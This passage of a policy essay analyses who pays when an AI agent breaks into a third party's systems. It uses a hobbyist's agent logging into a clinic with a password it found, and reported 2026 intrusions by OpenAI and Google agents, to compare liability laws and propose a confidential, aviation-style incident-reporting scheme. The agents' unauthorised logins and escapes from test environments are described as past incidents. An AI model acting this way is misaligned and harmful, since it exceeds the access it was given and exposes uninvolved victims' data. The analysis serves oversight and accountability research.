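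The directive would still not cover the clinic's invoice, because the clinic is a business and only human beings can claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A patient who needed treatment for anxiety after the intrusion might have a claim.

The directive also does not cover the hobbyist, who did not make or sell anything. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to prove fault against both users and suppliers of AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against operators therefore depend on each country's ordinary law. French courts generally compensate financial loss caused by carelessness, while German courts generally do not, so the clinic may have a better chance of compensation in France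 than in Germany.

### The clinic's $40,000

| Rule | Who could face a criminal charge | Who would probably bear the $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA today | Nobody, unless the hobbyist let the agent go on after noticing | The clinic |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | The hobbyist if reckless; the developer if it lacked reasonable safeguards | The developer, or the hobbyist if reckless |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | The clinic |
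| CLAIM Act draft | Nobody | The developer, if the clinic wins |
| AI LEAD Act | Nobody | The clinic, unless courts let companies sue |
| Ordinary negligence | Nobody | The clinic in many American states |
| Strict liability for operators, with insurance | Nobody | The hobbyist's insurer |
| EU directive | Nobody | The clinic, unless national law helps |

Most of these rules leave the victim to pay, because their drafters were thinking of injured people or crashed hospital systems. The most likely cost of a harmless intrusion is an investigation that finds nothing, which product liability law was not designed to cover. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) already counts that cost as loss. Extending the Act's right to sue, but not its criminal penalties, to intrusions by agents would help victims more than any new theory of defective software.

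Telling the clinic would usually help the clinic but only sometimes help the hobbyist. Her log shows which pages the agent opened, which may save investigators much of the work. American health privacy rules presume that an intrusion is a breach, which the clinic has to report to patients, unless it can show a low probability that the records were compromised. To show this, the clinic has to consider who saw the records and how far it has reduced the risk. This is much easier if the hobbyist identifies herself, hands over the log and deletes her copies.

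Whether the hobbyist knew about the login beforehand is the main question under the CFAA, and telling the clinic promptly is good evidence that she did not. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, her agent's log could hurt her if it showed an earlier incident that she had ignored. Strict liability without insurance gives her the strongest reason to stay silent, since she would owe $40,000 if she told the clinic and probably nothing if it never found her. Insurance reverses this, because policies commonly require prompt notice of an accident and she could lose her cover by staying silent. Policies also commonly forbid customers to admit fault, so insurers would have to let her describe what happened without waiting for a lawyer.

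### Criminal penalties for an act nobody chose

Murphy has argued that hacking is a crime and that executives whose products do it could face prison. The usual objection is correct that nobody at these companies chose the break-in, but somebody chose to run the agent with certain powers and supervision. Similarly, a drunk driver does not choose to hit anyone, but few people think he should face only a lawsuit.

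American food law has gone further than this. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem and did not. Supporters of the Hawley–Murphy bill could say that an AI executive who had read the incident reports was at least as well placed to act as he was.

But Park's fine was $250. Prison for a developer who merely "should have known" is a much heavier penalty for the same kind of fault. It would also discourage engineers from writing down their doubts about a safeguard, since a memo would be evidence against them. The standard for operators, recklessness, is easier to justify because it requires proof that the person knew of the danger. It would be better to apply recklessness to developers too and leave carelessness to private lawsuits. Prosecutors could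 still charge a company that ignored a known hole in its test environment.

The hobbyist should not face a charge on these facts. The harm was small, and she stopped the agent as soon as she knew.

### Who can prevent the harm

Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can add a safeguard for all its users at once. In the invented example of one accident a year per 5,000 users, a developer with a million users would see 200 accidents a year, costing the victims $8 million. A safeguard that cost $2 million and halved the number of accidents would prevent $4 million in losses a year. No user would pay $2 million for it alone, because it would save her an average of $4 a year.

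Developers also see failures across many users, so they can spot patterns that a single customer can't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) says that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and warns that the same weakness in its safeguards might have allowed a much larger mistake.

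Operators know other things. Only the hobbyist knew what she wanted the agent for and what it could safely do without. OpenAI staff listed good practices for agents in a 2023 paper, including limits on what an agent may do, human approval for risky steps, monitoring and a reliable way to stop it. Both sides have to contribute to most of these:

| Precaution | What the hobbyist could do | What the developer could do |
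|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Limit the agent to pages that open without a login | Offer that limit, and make it the default |
| Isolation | Run it where it cannot reach her own passwords | Provide such an environment with the product |
| Logging | Keep the log and read it | Mark each login clearly instead of burying it among hundreds of steps |
| Supervision | Check on the agent while it works | Make it stop and ask before using a password she has not supplied |

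Isolation, the main precaution in a company's tests, would not have protected the clinic, because an agent that gathers public data needs internet access. Permissions and a question at the right point would have prevented the incident. The hobbyist could set the limit in a minute if the option existed, but only the developer could create that option.

Supervision can also be unreliable. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that monitoring, incentives and other usual ways of controlling human agents may fail with systems that act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons that are hard to interpret. Requiring users to watch every step would remove most of the reason for using an agent. A more reasonable duty for a private user is to set the available limits, check the log soon after a task and stop the agent if something is wrong; the hobbyist did the last two.

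Both groups should therefore have duties, but the developer should have most of the liability when a private user runs a finished product as intended. The AI LEAD Act comes closest to this in principle. *Amazon v. Perplexity* points the other way, but the customer in that case had named the site.

When a company tests its own agents, there is nothing to divide.

### Students and large companies

A $40,000 judgment could bankrupt a student but would barely affect a company the size of OpenAI. That suggests separate rules for small and large operators, perhaps with a threshold based on revenue or computing power. But a small start-up can run the same models as a large company, and a student with an unrestricted hacking agent can quickly do a lot of damage.

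The standard of care in negligence depends partly on circumstances. A court would expect a laboratory, but not a student, to employ people to watch its tests overnight. Courts do not generally excuse beginners, however. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one after she hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. Lord Denning accepted that she was not morally at fault but said she should pay because she was insured. His reasoning supports including liability insurance in the price of an agent, and it is much less attractive when applied to students who have no insurance.

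Recklessness depends on what the accused knew, so it already distinguishes a company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times from someone using an agent for the first time. The company knows much more about the danger.

Liability should depend on what people do with agents rather than on the size of their operation. Someone who removes an agent's safeguards, or sets it to practise break-ins, should have to isolate it properly, whether she works in a dormitory or a laboratory. She should also pay for any intrusion that follows, because she chose the unusual risk and can usually avoid it by disconnecting the machine. Someone who uses an ordinary agent for an ordinary task should be liable only for carelessness. These rules would probably allow most student experiments, because a student can isolate a machine cheaply, but they would discourage dangerous experiments on the open internet.

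### Open-source developers

Many agents run on free software written by volunteers, or on models that anyone can download. Liability could lead the people who make them to stop releasing their work. A volunteer who gives away a browser tool earns nothing from it and cannot spread the cost of a judgment over customers.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including the free component, which it can test before selling.

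The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption. Its definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system, and its strict liability rule covers distribution as well as sale. The bill would also make it unlawful to limit liability unreasonably in a product's terms. Free software licences usually disclaim all liability, so a court might refuse to enforce those disclaimers.

The bill's main defence would fail too. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a user's substantial modification, but this covers only changes that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. An open-source licence authorises every change. If a stranger downloaded a volunteer's agent, deleted the line that made it ask before logging in and used it on a clinic's systems, the volunteer might have no defence under that clause. This serious flaw is probably an accident of drafting.

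One argument against a complete exemption is that users of a downloadable model can remove its safety limits, and its maker cannot monitor them or switch it off. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models may do the opposite, 葉 reports. Both sides have a commercial interest, since several of the companies profit when free models spread and Anthropic sells closed ones.

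The European test of commercial activity works well for the volunteer, but it is less clear how it applies to a large company that gives away a powerful model to attract customers to its other services. The directive does treat software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it. A clearer rule would exempt individuals and non-profit groups, and hold a company as liable for a free model as for a paid one, at least for weaknesses it knew about at release. If a user then stripped out the safeguards, the user should be liable. The clinic would still get nothing if that user had no money, and a shared insurance fund may be the only way to compensate victims of accidents like that.

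## Protected reporting of accidents with agents

Liability rules help a victim only if the victim finds out whose agent got into their system, and often only the operator knows. The hobbyist whose agent read a clinic's records may owe $40,000 if she reports it and nothing otherwise. Pilots face a similar choice, because a pilot who drifts from her assigned altitude may be the only person who knows why. For fifty years the United States has offered pilots leniency in exchange for reporting such incidents.

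### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountaintop. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. AI companies repeated this failure in 2026. Agents run by OpenAI and Google entered outside systems in May, and the public learned of it only months later, after the attack on Hugging Face.

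The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that people would distrust a programme run by an agency that could punish them (AOPA, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

Anyone can send a report. Under the procedure in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each one within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter for details. The top of the form is an "ID strip" with the reporter's name and address, which NASA date-stamps and returns without keeping a copy. NASA also removes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report, so the reporter holds the only proof of who wrote it.

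FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the strip is worth. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, and its regulations forbid it to use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It may still hear of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. The pilot can then produce her strip. The FAA may record that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

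- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot can file as many reports as she likes, but once the FAA records a violation against her, she loses the waiver for five years. NASA does not protect people who report crimes or accidents, and sends their reports, with names attached, to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the accident investigators. The waiver also covers only FAA penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue.

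### What the reports achieve

At first, ASRS received about 400 reports a month. It now receives more than 10,000 and has collected over 2.3 million in all. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to people who could fix a hazard, about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge an X painted on a closed piece of pavement after an alert that pilots might miss it. Reports also contributed to the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during the busiest parts of a flight.

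It is much harder to say how many crashes ASRS has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". American flying became far safer over the same decades, but for many reasons. The TWA crash also led the FAA to require airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which probably saved many lives.

The number of reports isn't a clean measure of the waiver's effect either, because some of the growth reflects easier paperwork. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to keep collecting the reports, NASA estimated that it would receive 126,000 ASRS reports a year, 107,100 of them forwarded by airlines from their own reporting systems. NASA also predicted "a significant loss of safety data" if the protections ended. It has an interest in saying so, but 640 members of the public also commented, overwhelmingly in support, and several mentioned the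 freedom to report without fear of reprisal.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a separate scheme for charter and business flying, in which monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation that runs the scheme thought pilots might be flying more safely, but also that fewer might be reporting.

### Why hospitals did worse

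American hospitals tried to copy aviation, with weaker results. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of cases in which hospital care had harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Every hospital in the sample had an incident reporting system, but staff had reported only 14% of the cases. In another 61% of the cases, staff had not thought the event was something to report. In the remaining 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time.

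A 2005 federal law had already made reports confidential if hospitals sent them to approved safety organisations, and had barred hospitals from punishing staff for reporting. But in 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the law did not protect records that the state required hospitals to keep, so a hospital could not be sure that a report would stay out of a patient's lawsuit. The national database meant to combine the reports opened only in 2019. Nurses also get nothing like the pilot's waiver, since they can still be punished for the mistakes they report.

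The larger problem was that staff didn't recognise the events, which no promise of leniency could have fixed. Operators of AI agents are likely to have the same trouble. An agent that finds a password and uses it to finish a task may record a success, and a busy user will see only the finished list of clinics. A reporting scheme would have to name events that anyone can spot in a log, such as a login with a password the user didn't supply.

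### Who must report AI incidents now

The main American reporting duties bind a few large companies and cover few incidents. California's came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models and will later cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would treat an attack by an AI agent like any other, but it binds companies only once the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has a final rule in force.

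| Law | Who must report | To whom, and how soon | Could the report be used against its author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes. The public cannot demand a copy, but officials may pass it to other agencies |
| RAISE Act | Much the same developers, for models built or run in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Probably. The state attorney general enforces the act |
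| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | Yes |
| CIRCIA | Victims in sectors such as energy, finance and health | CISA, 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Mostly not, but prosecutors may use it to pursue a crime arising from the incident |

SB 53 gives no immunity to a company that reports, and it leaves all other legal remedies in place. But it imposes a penalty of up to $1 million on a large developer that fails to report, so a company that thinks an incident qualifies has a reason to file. Few incidents qualify, however. A critical safety incident requires a death or an injury, harm from a "catastrophic" risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. California decided that the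 attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that the governor should have signed an earlier version instead of vetoing it in 2024. The earlier version would have counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster. It might have covered the Hugging Face case, though lawyers could have argued over whether the risk had demonstrably risen. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to its definition of an incident, which didn't cover the Hugging Face case.

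New York's law won't help much with this. The RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. But the part of the act's definition of an incident that covers deceptive models closely matches California's, as summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A voluntary code under the EU's AI Act, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, comes nearer to covering a break-in. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

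CIRCIA has the strongest protection. A regulator may not punish a company using information it got only from the company's report, and nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit. But the law protects victims, and is meant to encourage companies like Hugging Face to come forward. OpenAI, whose agents did the hacking, would have had nothing to report and could have become the target of the investigation.

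None of these laws requires anything of a private operator. Members of the public can report confidentially through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, and New York will have an equivalent. However, they must explain on the form why the event is a critical safety incident, and a stray login at a clinic isn't one. The RAISE Act "does not regulate AI deployers or ordinary users as a separate class", according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

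Without protection, a company that volunteers information takes a risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It kept disclosing incidents, and around the start of October the state's attorney general served it with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The lawsuit followed in November. The state had good reasons to investigate, and OpenAI's disclosures had been late and partial. Still, a lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude from these events that it is safer to say as little as possible.

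Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked senators in September to require companies to show their incident logs to outsiders, LaCasse reports. Compulsory disclosure would work for a few laboratories that inspectors can visit, but not for millions of private users, because nobody will hear about their accidents unless those users choose to report them.

### What a scheme for agents would need

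NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) mostly collects reports of near misses, which have no victim, and its protection doesn't cover accidents. NASA also deletes the identities of those involved, which the victim of an agent's break-in would need to know. A reporting scheme for agents therefore needs two channels, one for confidential reports and one for telling victims who was responsible.

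The first would be for near misses, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment but enters nobody's system, or one that tries a password it has found and fails to log in. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts such events as incidents, though it found no agreed definition. The aviation model fits these cases well. An independent body could remove the names, look for patterns and warn developers. CISA already receives reports of security flaws and cannot prosecute anyone, but it belongs to the same department as the Secret Service, and a Secret Service agent helped to arrest Aaron Swartz. NIST, the standards agency, has no police and might be easier to trust.

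The second channel would cover actual intrusions. An operator would earn protection by meeting a few conditions, starting with prompt notice to the victim. The ten days that pilots get are too long, because somebody else may use an exposed password the next day. A first notice could be due within 24 hours, saying which system the agent entered, when, and how. If the operator can't work out who owns the system, the independent body could pass the notice on. The deadline should run from when the operator knew or should have known of the intrusion, as it does for pilots. This rule matters more for agents than for aircraft, because it keeps a company from gaining an advantage by not reading its logs.

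The operator would also have to keep the agent's log and give the victim the part that concerns the victim's systems. The operator should not have to hand over the rest, which may contain its own passwords or another victim's records. An operator that deleted any of the log would lose the protection.

How much an operator can help with repair depends on who the operator is. A hobbyist cannot rebuild a clinic's website, but she can stop the agent, answer the investigators' questions and delete her copies once they say they no longer need them. A developer can do much more by changing the product so that the same accident stops happening to everyone. The FAA has a separate programme that can let airlines avoid fines for violations they disclose, provided they correct the underlying problem.

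In return, the operator would get limited immunity from criminal charges. The weaker kind, use immunity, stops prosecutors from using the report or anything they learn from it, but they can still bring a case with other evidence. The stronger kind rules out any charge over the event. Pilots get a version of both. Private operators probably need the stronger kind. If the hobbyist had watched her agent for ten minutes before she realised that the password wasn't hers, use immunity would still leave her relying on a prosecutor to believe her, and she would keep quiet if she was unsure of that. The immunity should also bind state prosecutors. Congress can probably arrange at least part of this, since the Supreme Court upheld a federal law in 2003 that keeps certain road-safety records out of state courts.

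The clinic should keep its right to compensation. As in the economic model of self-reporting, an operator who pays nothing after reporting an accident has little reason to take care, and one who would have to pay too much won't report it. An insurer could therefore pay the clinic and charge the operator a modest excess.

### Would it excuse carelessness?

Aviation faced this objection early. In 1979 the captain of a Boeing 737 landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming, and he later claimed the waiver. The Ninth Circuit refused it in 1982 because his conduct had been reckless and so was not inadvertent. The judges reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice, even if he hopes it won't fall. The law firm Shackelford describes a later case in which the safety board denied the waiver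 for conduct that was not deliberate but that the board did not consider inadvertent either.

The coffee cup test is useful for agents but dangerous if applied loosely. Almost every operator chose what the agent was allowed to do, so a hostile prosecutor could describe almost any accident as a cup left on the edge of a table. A statute should instead exclude reckless people from protection. The hobbyist would be protected the first time, but not if she had ignored a similar login the week before. If OpenAI had promptly found and reported its agents' intrusions in May, it might have earned protection for them. It would have had a much weaker claim in July, when it ran dangerous models again with two months of warnings available to it.

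### Would the reports swamp whoever receives them?

Linda Connell, then the director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only 20% of reports. An expert read the rest quickly. This is roughly how a screening system ought to work, provided that the first reading catches the urgent cases. NASA also merges reports of the same event into a single record, which would help if one bad update sent thousands of agents into the same unsecured system.

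The cost is modest. ASRS spends about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. At the invented rate of one accident a year for every 5,000 users, ten million private users would produce 2,000 reports, less than a week's work for ASRS. Near misses would be far more numerous, especially if agents filed reports automatically. Machine-written reports have already overwhelmed some small teams that maintain free software. Developers could filter near misses before forwarding them, as airlines do, but they shouldn't be allowed to filter reports of actual intrusions, since some of those will be about their own mistakes.

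*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from a group of policy researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment, describes how to sort incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape California's law for years. For now, though, the state may have few reports to sort. Its first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and may contain very little under the current definition of an incident.

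### Would large companies buy leniency?

A laboratory with a legal department could routinely secure immunity by filing a perfect report after every accident. NASA's scheme largely avoids this problem because its reports come from individuals, not businesses, which is a good reason to protect engineers more generously than their employers. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported that agents had read an unrelated business's customer files might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

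The five-year rule is too blunt for companies. A company that runs thousands of tests a year would use up its protection in the first month and have no reason to report later accidents. A better rule would deny immunity when the company has failed to fix the cause of an earlier accident. It would protect the company after an escape through a newly discovered hole, but not after a second escape through the same hole.

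Companies also shouldn't get anonymity for actual intrusions. Only a handful of laboratories run hundreds of experimental agents at once, so competitors could usually identify the company in an unnamed report, while the public often couldn't. The company would still have to compensate the victim in full and pay civil penalties, such as those California is seeking from OpenAI. Those penalties matter more to a company of that size than a criminal charge that prosecutors were unlikely to bring.
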